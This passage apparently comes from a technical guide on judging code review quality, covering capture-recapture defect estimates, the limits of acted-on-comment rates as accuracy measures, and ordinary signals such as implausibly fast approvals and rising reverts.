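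El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two capable inspectors reviewing a document with 30 defects. When all the defects were easy to find, the typical estimate was 3 percent too low. It was 30 percent too low when 10 of the defects were hard to find, and 57 percent too low when 20 were. Briand and colleagues also found that the estimates tended to be too low in real inspections of requirements documents. They found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

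A confidence interval doesn't correct this, because it accounts only for chance variation. For the two models, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 88 to 115 defects, which excludes the true 150. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single estimates because they are more informative. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, propose correcting the estimate using experience from earlier inspections. Briand and colleagues tried a similar adjustment and found that it had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed.

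The estimate is more useful as a minimum. Chang and Zhang show that, apart from chance, reviewers have missed at least the estimated number of defects if each reviewer is no less likely to find a defect that the other has found. The two models had missed more than the estimated 17. If the estimate is already too high to accept, the team needs another review, but a low estimate is no reason to stop. For example, a team that wanted reviewers to find 70 percent of the defects would have wrongly been satisfied with the two models, because they found 85 of an estimated 102 defects, or 83 percent, when the true figure was 57 percent.

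The estimate can also be too high. A reviewer who looks only for security flaws and one who checks only behaviour will share few findings, even if they find everything between them. Unconfirmed false alarms also distort the count, and agreement between reviewers doesn't confirm a finding. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw, but a single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

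### Why the share of comments acted on is not accuracy

Review tools often report the share of their comments that led authors to change the code. This share measures neither precision, because authors can misjudge a comment, nor recall, because it leaves out every defect the reviewer didn't mention.

Even if every comment were judged correctly, recall would remain almost unknown. In an example by Chang and Zhang, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 submitted papers to human experts, who accept 120. Precision is 60 percent, but nobody has judged the other 800 papers. Recall could be anywhere from 13 percent, if all of those are acceptable, to 100 percent, if none are.

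Posting fewer comments can also raise the share that authors act on, a problem Kwon describes for precision. Suppose authors act on 50 of a reviewer's 100 comments. A new filter removes 60 comments, including 20 that authors would have acted on. Authors now act on 30 of the remaining 40, so the share rises from 50 to 75 percent even though the team loses 20 useful comments. The team can detect this loss by keeping the removed comments and having someone check a random sample.

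### Signs that review is failing

Audits and planted defects take time to produce results, so a team should also watch its ordinary records for trouble.

Approvals may come faster than anyone could have read the code. A reviewer who opens a 600-line change and approves it four minutes later would have had to read 9,000 lines an hour, 60 times Fagan's rate. The calculation should leave out generated files and other lines that nobody needs to read. It doesn't work for model reviewers, so the team should check the models' logs to see whether they opened the surrounding files and ran any tests.

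Authors may also start to ignore comments. The team should count the comments that led to neither a reply nor a change, then have someone judge whether each of 20 of them was correct. If most are wrong, the reviewer is raising too many false alarms. If most are right, authors have stopped paying attention, and defects are being merged after a reviewer has pointed them out.

A rising share of reverted changes is a later sign that review is missing more defects, since the defects have already done some harm. The share can also rise because monitoring has improved or changes have become easier to undo. A steady share doesn't prove that review is catching enough defects either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts declined slightly even as people reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

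When one of these signs appears, the team should re-read a larger random sample of the changes the reviewer or group approved. Managers shouldn't use the figures to appraise individuals, a rule Fagan already applied to inspection results. A reviewer who knows that approval times count toward an appraisal can leave the page open for half an hour before approving.
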